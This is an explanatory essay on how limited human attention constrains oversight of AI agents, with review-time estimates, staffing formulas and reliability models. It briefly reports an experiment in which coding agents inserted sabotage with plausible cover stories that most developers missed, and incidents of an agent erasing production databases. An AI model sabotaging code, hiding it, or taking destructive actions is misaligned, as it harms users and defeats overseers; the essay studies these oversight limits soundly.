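# Human attention as a limit on the oversight of AI agents

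## What overseers do and why their attention runs short

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task on a person's behalf over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. An overseer is a person who checks an agent's actions so that they can notice and stop harmful or mistaken ones. The overseer is often the user who started the agent. One user can now run many agents at a time, but has no more working hours in which to check them.

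Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, describes days with more than fifty agent threads open across many software projects. The agents did the middle of the work alone. At the end, Jozefiak tested each result, checked its quality and approved or corrected it, switching subjects between decisions. A single check took almost no effort, but after a week of fifty checks a day, Jozefiak no longer had the energy for a strategy game in the evening.

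Each of those checks is a review, which here means a single check, by a person or an AI, of an action, a plan or a finished output. The attention budget is the hours of careful review that the available overseers can supply in a given period. If Jozefiak spent an eight-hour day only reviewing fifty results, each would get a little under ten minutes, but the day must also include instructions, corrections and the rest of the job.

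Fifty threads is far more than usual. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in their own research organisation at Microsoft, all experienced with parallel agents. Eight of them typically worked with three sessions at once. Even at that scale, developers missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was building which feature. One who ran five or six at a time answered questions or redirected agents almost constantly. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) named the speed of his own reviewing as the natural bottleneck, but he took up parallel agents anyway.

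### Four ways to oversee an agent

How much attention a check takes depends a good deal on when it happens. In the most familiar arrangement, a person approves single actions. The agent stops at an approval prompt, a request that the person must allow or refuse before the agent can, say, delete a file. Deciding well takes longer than clicking a button, because the person needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what the action might set off. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person must judge every decision point as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of a plan with many steps. Repeated prompts also lead to approval fatigue, the habit of allowing requests without reading them. Prompts are still common, partly because, as Passi and Singh observe in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a confirmation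 box is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

An overseer who watches in real time has a different problem, because the agent keeps working while they read. They have to pick out what matters from a stream of logs, plans and tool calls, and step in before an early mistake compounds. Choosing the right thing to look at makes this much easier. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents on data about fruit flies, where a researcher showed them a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong, and a person who knows flies can see this at a glance.

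Steering is the oversight work done before a run. The overseer may limit which directories and services the agent can reach, set a budget for computing time, revise the plan with the agent, or break a large task into smaller ones. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight work, two of which are steering: setting controls in advance and planning jointly with the agent. Steering can save a great deal of later checking. For example, an overseer doesn't have to check whether the agent erased a database it had no access to. But the overseer has to anticipate failures before seeing them.

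Auditing happens after the agent has finished. The overseer can choose when to do it and work without interruption, but any harm is already done, and the record may be very long. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers gave it a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log was 7,230 words long.

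Skipping the log is also risky, because a wrong method can produce an acceptable answer. In the fly laboratory, an agent had to average the speed of each fly and then average across the group. It used one fly to represent them all. Because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and a check of the output alone would have missed the error.

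Working developers mix these arrangements and save effort on all of them. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their interviewees aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### Time, expertise and authority

An overseer who is short of time or attention may skip the check that would have caught an error, or only skim the work. But an overseer can also check carefully and still miss an error for lack of expertise. The fly researchers, for example, worried about an error that arises when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs and the plot looks plausible, so only someone who knows the conventions will suspect anything.

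Other overseers see the problem but lack the authority to stop the work or the incentive to object. Passi and Singh use the existing term "moral crumple zones" for people who are in a position to take the blame for harm but not to prevent it. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, European data protection regulators do not accept a token human review of an automated decision. They expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data.

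Adding reviewers or hours helps when overseers lack time and attention, but not when they cannot read the code or have no authority to halt the project. In practice, these causes are hard to separate. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. The experimenters attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review, 22% to plausible cover stories and 11% to trust built up through routine use. Minimal review was the most common cause, but people may review minimally because they are hurried or because they see no reason to look more closely.

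### Working memory, switching and reading speed

Working memory briefly holds whatever a person is thinking about, and it has room for only a handful of items. Overseeing even one agent fills much of it with the goal, the plan, the current state and the steps already taken. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do not help people manage this load. Someone overseeing several agents has to keep this information in mind for each one, or rebuild it when returning to that agent. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani repeats Willison's remark that four parallel agents leave a person worn out for the day by 11am, an anecdote consistent with Jozefiak's.

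Switching between tasks has a cost beyond the seconds it takes to change windows. The psychologist Sophie Leroy's term for part of it is attention residue: thoughts about an unfinished task persist and take up working memory that the next task needs. The blog post *Stop Multitasking. Parallel Agent Workflows Are Making You Slower* describes that work alongside a study by Parnin and Rugaber, who analysed 10,000 recorded programming sessions from 86 developers. After an interruption, developers resumed coding within a minute in only 10% of sessions. That study predates coding agents, so it gives no figure for a switch between two of them. My guess would be

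 that coming back to an agent's code is harder than coming back to one's own.

Better tools can reduce the switching. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planner, a log and a dashboard showing which agents needed input. In short coding tasks, the developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and reported less switching. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. The tools helped mainly with keeping track of agents, which draws on the same attention as judging their work.

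Reading speed is the easiest limit to quantify. Long and colleagues use an estimate that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. They convert this to roughly 5.3 tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments in which language models produce text) and cite a measured output of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second for coding agents, so one agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads. At 238 words a minute, the Magentic-One log takes half an hour to read once. The ratio overstates the backlog, because nobody needs to read everything an agent writes and agents spend some of their time waiting for tools. But reviewers also need time to judge what they read.

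### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that the reviewer flags. The table uses invented numbers for a reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% who checks 10 dangerous actions and 10,000 safe ones.

| | Reviewer flags the action | Reviewer lets it pass |
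|---|---|---|
| Action is dangerous | Hit: 9 | Miss: 1 |
| Action is safe | False alarm: 500 | Correct pass: 9,500 |

Even though this reviewer is good, only 9 of the 509 flags, fewer than 2%, point to real danger, and somebody has to spend time on the other 500. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer because one who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reviewer in the table, but would miss every real danger.

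### Why rare errors matter so much

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", an argument that Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. A machine takes over the routine work, and a person stays on to step in when it fails. Without the routine work, that person gradually loses skill and, more immediately, loses track of what the system is doing. A better machine therefore leaves the person less prepared when it fails. Passi and Singh likewise conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its overseers become complacent more easily.

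There is an obvious reply, which is that a better machine also fails less often. Whether that is enough depends on the numbers. The harm that slips past an overseer is, on average,

missed harm = N × p × (1 − h) × c

where N is the number of actions, p the share of them that are dangerous, h the hit rate and c the average cost of a miss. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of them dangerous, and its overseer catches 90% of those. Ten get through. A better agent errs a tenth as often, but its overseer has grown inattentive and catches only half: five get through, so the improvement has paid off. If people then give the better agent ten times as much work, the number rises to fifty.

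The formula doesn't include correct approvals, so thousands of them don't offset one very damaging miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the incidents in which an agent from the software company Replit erased databases as an example of an irreversible error in production. Overseers can't count on undoing such errors. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has acted on the outside world.

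### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

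These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 set new starting dates, which the Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

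Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even after those dates. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, because that classification depends on uses such as education or the administration of justice. They also find that providers, the companies that build AI systems, must specify oversight measures, but that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers, who use the systems, to put complex measures into practice.

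Article 14 does not limit overseers' workload, either by capping the number of systems per overseer or by setting a minimum time per review. The only number it gives is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempted. The European Commission's *Article 26* text comes closest to a workload rule. It requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the task and to give them the "necessary support". A regulator might interpret that support to include enough time, but the article does not specify how much.

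## How much agent work there is to review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has measured how much work agents do for its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for each job, staff surveys, Slack communication patterns, calendars, job interview score cards and interviews with 17 employees.

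The company sells the product it studied. Park (2026) notes in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, that the company published only aggregate figures, so nobody outside can rerun the analysis. But the definitions behind the figures are available, so readers can check what each figure measures.

### Six agent hours for each employee hour

In August 2026, agents in interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. This figure excludes agents that run by themselves. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. Over a 40-hour working week, six to one amounts to 240 agent hours per employee, and 19 to one amounts to 760, the equivalent of more than four agents running day and night all week.

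The ratio depends partly on how Wilmers and colleagues counted hours. They estimated employees' hours by multiplying the headcount by 40 hours a week. If people at Anthropic work 50 hours, the ratio falls to 4.8. For agents, they included the time of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Three subagents that each work for an hour on one request add three hours, even if the employee gets a single answer to read. They also left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains. Shorter waits apparently stay in, so some of the six hours may be idle time.

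The ratio is also too low because it leaves out agents that work without an employee directing them. When these are included, agent hours first exceeded employee hours in March 2026. Interactive hours are only part of that total, so if the total roughly equaled employee hours in March, interactive hours per employee grew about sixfold or more in five months. The company was also growing quickly, tripling in size within a year, so total agent work grew even faster. Five months at one company is a short period to project from, but human working hours can't grow nearly that fast.

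### Agents waiting for people

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

The 80% figure probably overstates how stretched people are, because waiting time can grow without anyone being busier. If an agent works for an hour and then waits 15 minutes for an answer, waiting makes up 20% of the session. If the developer goes home and replies after 15 hours instead, the share rises to 94%. The 30-minute cut-off applies to the count of agent hours. Unless the waiting figure has a similar limit, it includes nights and weekends.

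A waiting agent may not matter much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. A developer who lets five agents wait while reading the work of a sixth may be doing the right thing, but would still raise the waiting share.

The interviews are better evidence of strain. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. When employees can't tell how urgent a request is, they have to open it to find out, and this sorting takes attention before any review begins.

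Meetings take time that employees could spend reviewing agents' work. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff without management duties spent 16% more. Part of the overall increase comes from the company's growth, but it leaves less time for review whatever the cause.

### Reading everything the agents write

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read all the output of their interactive sessions. They counted the tokens that Claude produced, converted them at 0.75 words per token and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At those rates, an hour of reading covers 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens. The last column of the table is based on an employee reading for ten hours a week, a quarter of a 40-hour week.

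| Department | Reading time per person per week | Words | Tokens | Share readable in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 180,000 | 240,000 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 390,000 | 520,000 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 645,000 | 860,000 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 6.4 million | 8.5 million | 2.4% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer who read without sleeping would finish less than half of the 424 hours of reading. At 238 words a minute, the estimate that Long and colleagues use, the reading would take 445 hours. Even at twice the speed Anthropic assumes, it would take 212. The conversion from tokens to words is less certain, because 0.75 is a rule of thumb for English prose and much of what engineers' agents write is code. But the 424-hour estimate would have to be ten times too high for the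 reading to fit into a working week.

Agents write fast enough to make this amount of text plausible. Long and colleagues cite a speed of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents. At that speed, a single agent would need 50 to 70 hours of uninterrupted writing to produce 8.5 million tokens. Several agents working for one person can produce that much in a week and still spend most of their time running tools or waiting.

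However, nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, which includes commands, drafts that the agent later overwrites and near-identical edits to hundreds of files. A good test or plot can save a reviewer from reading thousands of lines.

Reading all of it wouldn't be enough either. Output tokens include only what the model writes, but to judge whether a change is correct, a reviewer may also have to read the files the agent opened and the results its tools returned. And 250 words a minute is a speed for reading prose, which is much easier than finding a mistake in code.

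So 424 hours is a poor estimate of how long proper oversight would take. The differences between departments are more informative. Someone in marketing could read everything their agents write and have most of the week left for other work. An engineer with ten hours for review can read only about 2% of the text, so the quality of the oversight depends mostly on which 2% they pick.

### Work spent managing the agents

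Meta-work is the work people do to manage agents, such as writing their instructions, building monitors and checking their output. At Anthropic, it rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

Wilmers and colleagues obtained these figures by running an automatic classifier on a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The classifier counted a chat as meta-work if it concerned writing skills (reusable instructions) for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and monitors for groups of agents, or documenting ways of working. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Even if only 200 of the summaries came from each end of the period, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points around the 10% and 6 around the 22%, too small to account for the gap. The classifier's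 mistakes are a bigger worry, since a one-line summary often doesn't show what a chat was for. The 29% for infrastructure is also based on a smaller part of the sample.

The 22% is a share of sessions, which vary in length, so it doesn't measure the share of working time that employees spend on oversight. It leaves out checking that people do without Claude, such as reading through a code change themselves. It also includes work that steers agents rather than checking what they did, such as writing standing instructions for them. The number of these instructions went from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

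In other meta-work, people try to hand the management to more agents. Hochstein's examples from the study include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and loops in which one agent reviews another's output.

Anthropic's own survey offers rough support for this. In April 2026 the company asked staff an open question about how AI had changed their daily work, and 20% of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes. Token Runner stresses that this is a share of the answers, not of the staff. The figure also doesn't measure how many hours the managing took.

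### More code, with the same error rate

Code reviewers mainly deal with commits, the saved changes that programmers add to a shared codebase, rather than tokens. By Anthropic's count, commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Data scientists ran 3.1 times as many queries, legal staff handled 3.1 times as many contracts, and deals per salesperson rose to 1.7 times their earlier level. These figures measure output, not the review backlog, but where each commit or contract needs a check, the number of checks rises with output.

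More commits would be less of a burden if they contained fewer errors. Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They found no difference in how much of the code engineers deleted within 90 days, deleted as part of a bug fix, or explicitly reverted. This is good news about the quality of the agents' code, but if the rate of reverts held steady while commits rose fivefold, engineers had about five times as many changes to revert.

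Revert rates can overstate the quality of code because engineers only revert the errors they notice. If they check each commit less closely as the number of commits grows, more errors will stay in the code without raising the revert rate. Comparing agents' and people's commits within the same month and directory doesn't remove this problem if people check the agents' code less carefully than their own. Commit counts are also hard to compare, since an agent may split work into five commits that a person would have saved as one.

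Some of the extra work is new. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as interactive dashboards and exploratory projects. An employee who hands an existing task to an agent can spend some of the time saved on checking the result, but a new task saves no time, so any review it needs adds to the existing workload.

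### Users outside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a far broader group, about 235,000 users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, across about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user and Claude took about four turns each. Each prompt led to an average of around ten actions, sometimes more than a hundred, and 2,400 words of output. A session therefore produced roughly 40 actions and 9,600 words, which would take about 38 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

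If Claude Code stopped for permission before every action, someone who ran ten sessions a day of about 40 actions each would face about 400 approval prompts. In practice, users can let many actions through automatically, and an agent takes roughly ten actions between instructions from a person. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so most of the choices a reviewer would find in the log were not made by the user.

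The amount also depends on the user's expertise. When the classifier rated the user a novice in the subject, the agent produced about five actions and 600 words per prompt, which takes a little over two minutes to read. Experts, who are best able to spot mistakes, had the most to review, with 12 actions and 3,200 words per prompt, or about 13 minutes of reading.

These sessions show how unusual Anthropic's engineers are. To produce 6.4 million words in a week at 2,400 words per prompt, an engineer would have to write about 2,650 prompts, more than one a minute for a 40-hour week. Nobody works like that, so the engineers' agents must produce far more text per prompt, probably because one prompt can set many subagents to work. The two measurements also come from different months, and agent use at the company was growing fast in between.

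Anthropic's staff have early access to the company's models and are strongly encouraged to use them. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes one employee on the "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy, but other employers may adopt agents more slowly or organise the work differently. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company that only adds an agent to existing jobs may never see ratios like six to one. All 58 companies are Anthropic customers, so the interviews leave out organisations that use only other agents or none.

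### From agents to reviewers

An organisation that wants to plan its oversight can turn figures like these into a number of staff:

reviewers = A × r × q × s ÷ (3,600 × u)

Here A is the number of agents running at once, r the actions each takes per hour, q the share of actions that a person reviews and s the seconds per review. The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. The last term, u, is utilisation, the share of an overseer's working time spent on demands from the supervised systems.

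Suppose a company runs 100 agents during office hours, each taking 60 actions an hour, and wants a person to review every action. The Claude Code sessions contain about 240 words per action, which take just under a minute to read, so 60 seconds per review is a reasonable first estimate. The agents' 6,000 actions an hour would then take 100 hours to review. If reviewers can spend 75% of their time reviewing, the company needs 133 of them, more than one for each agent. At Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour, it would need eight reviewers for every employee.

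The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were. The ranges are guesses at what an organisation might plausibly face.

| Input | Range | Reviewers needed | Largest answer divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 50 to 200 | 67 to 267 | 4 |
| Actions per agent per hour | 20 to 120 | 44 to 267 | 6 |
| Share of actions reviewed | 1% to 100% | 1.3 to 133 | 100 |
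| Seconds per review | 5 to 300 | 11 to 667 | 60 |
| Utilisation | 90% to 50% | 111 to 200 | 1.8 |

Doubling any of the first four inputs doubles the answer, but they differ in how much they can vary. The share of actions reviewed has the widest range and is the one the organisation can set most freely.

Reviewing only 1% of actions saves less work than the table implies, because a sensible selection would consist mainly of difficult cases. If each takes ten minutes instead of one, the company needs 13 reviewers rather than 1.3. That is still a tenth of the original number, but the reviewers can catch dangerous actions only if those actions are among the 1%.

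Grouping actions does little by itself to reduce the work. If the company had people review each agent's work after every ten actions, the number of reviews would fall from 6,000 an hour to 600. But each review would cover 2,400 words and take nearly ten minutes to read, so the total time would stay almost the same. Grouping does save some switching between agents and lets reviewers skip steps that later ones have made irrelevant, but large savings require leaving some of the work unread.

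Agents can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a reviewer works about 40. Reviewing every action around the clock would therefore take 4.2 times as many people, or 560 for the same 100 agents. The company could avoid most of that increase by letting agents wait until morning, but the agents would then spend a larger share of their time waiting.

The easiest way to reduce the number of reviewers is to shorten each review, because that requires no decision about which actions to skip. At five seconds per action, 11 people could review all 6,000 actions an hour. The company could truthfully report that a person had approved every action, but a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would have read about 21 of the 240 words in each one.

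## Whether human effort must grow with agent output

In the staffing formula, doubling the number of agents doubles the number of reviewers because the share of actions that people review stays the same. If an organisation could lower that share as its agents did more, the same staff could keep up.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described a limit on computers with many processors. The processors can share some parts of a program, while other parts have to run one step after another. If p is the portion of the running time that they can share and N is the number of processors, then

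speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

As N grows, p ÷ N shrinks towards zero but 1 − p doesn't, so the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and agents can do nine of those hours but a person has to do the tenth. Nine agents working in parallel finish their part in an hour, so the job takes two hours. Nine hundred agents finish the same part in 36 seconds, but the job still takes just over an hour.

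Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors take on bigger problems. People with more agents do too, but they escape the limit only if the extra work needs less human judgement per hour than the old work did.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who work with agents. A task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort is then

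H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Each term is an average effort per decision. Telling the agent what to do takes ν, at one unit per novel decision. Verifying the output takes c_v, correcting errors takes c_c, and breaking the task into pieces that an agent can handle takes c_d.

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs for each size. In the medium-novelty setting, 30% of decisions were novel, and the agent got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. The more capable agent faced the same share of novel decisions but got 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, and also caught 80% of its own errors. Verifying each decision took 0.05 units of effort for the first agent and 0.02 for the second. Correcting each remaining error took 2 units. The simulation did not include the effort of breaking up the task.

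These settings are enough to work out the expected effort by hand, as in the first four rows of the table.

| Effort per decision | Medium-novelty agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent what to do | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Verifying | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Correcting | 0.490 | 0.039 |
| Expected total | 0.840 | 0.359 |
| Total in Liang's simulation | 0.841 | 0.360 |
| Scaling exponent in Liang's simulation | 1.004 | 1.004 |

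Effort grows in proportion to E raised to a power, called the scaling exponent. If the exponent is 1, a task twice as large takes twice the effort, but if it is 0.5, the larger task takes only 41% more.

An exponent near 1 means linear growth, which follows from the assumptions. Every decision has the same chance of needing a person, so twice as many decisions need twice the effort on average. Liang acknowledges this and calls the derivation bookkeeping. The simulation confirms that the code matches the equation, but it doesn't show whether real work behaves this way.

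The model also provides little evidence about oversight in particular. Verification makes up only about 6% of the effort for either agent, and nearly all of the improvement comes from having fewer errors to correct. The person corrects every error the agent leaves, so the simulation assumes that a reviewer can catch them all with 0.05 units of effort or less per decision. Real reviewers would have to put in more effort or leave some errors uncorrected.

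Liang's more interesting claim is that effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless all four terms are zero. Better agents only reduce the effort per decision. The reduction from 0.841 to 0.360 is large, but a 2.3-fold increase in output would offset it. Liang considers proportional growth the prediction most likely to be wrong, because it fails if some of the assumptions do.

### Instructions that cover many decisions

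The model treats decisions as independent, but a single instruction, such as "Follow the company's accounting rules", can settle thousands of them. Liang accepts that this saves a lot of effort and suggests that total effort might grow as E to the power of 1 − ε, where ε is small. The paper doesn't derive a value for ε, though the effort required depends heavily on it. A task 1,000 times as large takes about 500 times the effort if ε is 0.1, but only about 32 times if ε is 0.5.

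Liang expects a small saving because people often find out what they want only when they see a result. Someone might ask an agent to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The person may well reject an app that is legally doubtful or one that collapses after six months, though the instruction mentioned neither problem. Each objection adds to the instructions. Liang expects larger tasks to lead to more objections, which is plausible, but offers no measurements.

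Human effort could also grow more slowly if agents learned during a task. Suppose the first decision is certain to be novel, the second has a 1/2 chance, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would then contain about 7.5 novel ones on average, and a task of a million about 14.4. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned like this. Agents can keep earlier corrections in their context, the text they have available while working, but they don't update their weights, the numbers that training sets.

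Both would mainly reduce the effort of giving instructions. An agent that knows exactly what its user wants can still make mistakes, so somebody or something has to check its work.

### Checking a proof without reading it

In Liang's model, verification takes human effort because a person has to inspect the output. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the inspecting. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step.

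On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. At one line a second, a person working 40 hours a week would need more than two years to read it. One independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

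The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Only that statement needed a human reader. It was short, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.

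A careless reading of the statement can undo all this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be discovered. A true but weaker statement is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but anyone who assumed that the checked code proved the main result would have been wrong for about 13% of the papers.

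Statements can also be long. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. People must still read these definitions, but the amount of reading depends on how many new ones the statement needs. The proof can grow by millions of lines without adding to that reading.

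People also have to trust the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal proof of consistency that assumes set theory is consistent. Building these took expert attention, but each one can check any number of proofs.

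Until recently, writing a proof that a computer could check took far more work than reading it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and supposes that research papers take 20 times as long per page. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours to convert a 166-page paper from OpenAI into a form a computer could check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the estimate is 6,640 hours.

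The method also works for some software. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a file compression library, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. This is possible because correct compression can be defined, whereas there is no such definition for a good business strategy or a tactful email. Liang lists strategy, design and writing among the tasks that people have to keep checking. Many ordinary agent actions also need this checking. For example, whether an agent should delete a file depends on whether its user still wants it.

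Checking a proof doesn't explain it either. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a human-readable guide to the proof. Its 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still incomplete. A mathematician who only wants to use the theorem can skip the guide.

### How far apart checks can be

Where a machine can't check everything, an overseer can stop a long run at intervals and correct any error before the agent builds on it. Liang calculates the longest interval k from the reliability p of each step and the reliability R that a whole stretch should have:

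k = ln R ÷ ln p, rounded down

| Reliability per step | Steps between checks, 80% reliable stretches | Steps between checks, 99% reliable stretches | Checks in 10,000 steps, 80% reliable stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | None possible | 2,500 |
| 99% | 22 | 1 | 454 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 10 | 44 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 100 | 4 |

Liang writes that as agents improve, the frequency of checks falls "only logarithmically with capability". The formula doesn't support this. When errors are rare, the interval k between checks is roughly 0.22 ÷ (1 − p) for 80% reliable stretches, so an agent with a tenth of the errors can go ten times as far between checks. Liang also argues that each extra nine of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same engineering effort. In that case, the interval grows exponentially with effort, since each further equal amount of effort multiplies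 it by ten. In another of the paper's calculations, small errors add up to a gradual drift, and halving the typical error quadruples the interval.

Liang is right that if agents' reliability stays the same, twice as many steps need twice as many checks. Better agents save human attention only if their error rate falls faster than their output grows. At Anthropic, interactive agent hours per employee grew about sixfold or more in five months. If the agents took as many steps per hour as before, their error rate would have had to fall to about a sixth of its earlier level or lower to keep the number of checks per employee steady.

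As with grouped actions, longer intervals save little reading unless the person checks only the current state of the work, for example by running tests on the code. An 80% standard is also modest, since one interval in five contains an error. Raising the standard to 99% shortens the interval for the 99.9% reliable agent from 223 steps to 10.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure fitted agents' results on a suite of 170 tasks fairly well. If the risk is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of that. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who produced the data, found a larger gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with the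 80% length four to six times shorter than the 50% length.

Later evidence conflicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's more recent view that the risk declines as a task goes on, but shows that the same results could arise if the risk were constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. In one data release, such runs suggested that the risk rises during a task for five leading models, although a loose link between task length and difficulty could produce the same pattern. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also found that the risk accelerates, and recommends planning for shorter runs than the constant-risk formula allows. Until this is clearer, it seems safest to treat the intervals in the table as upper limits.

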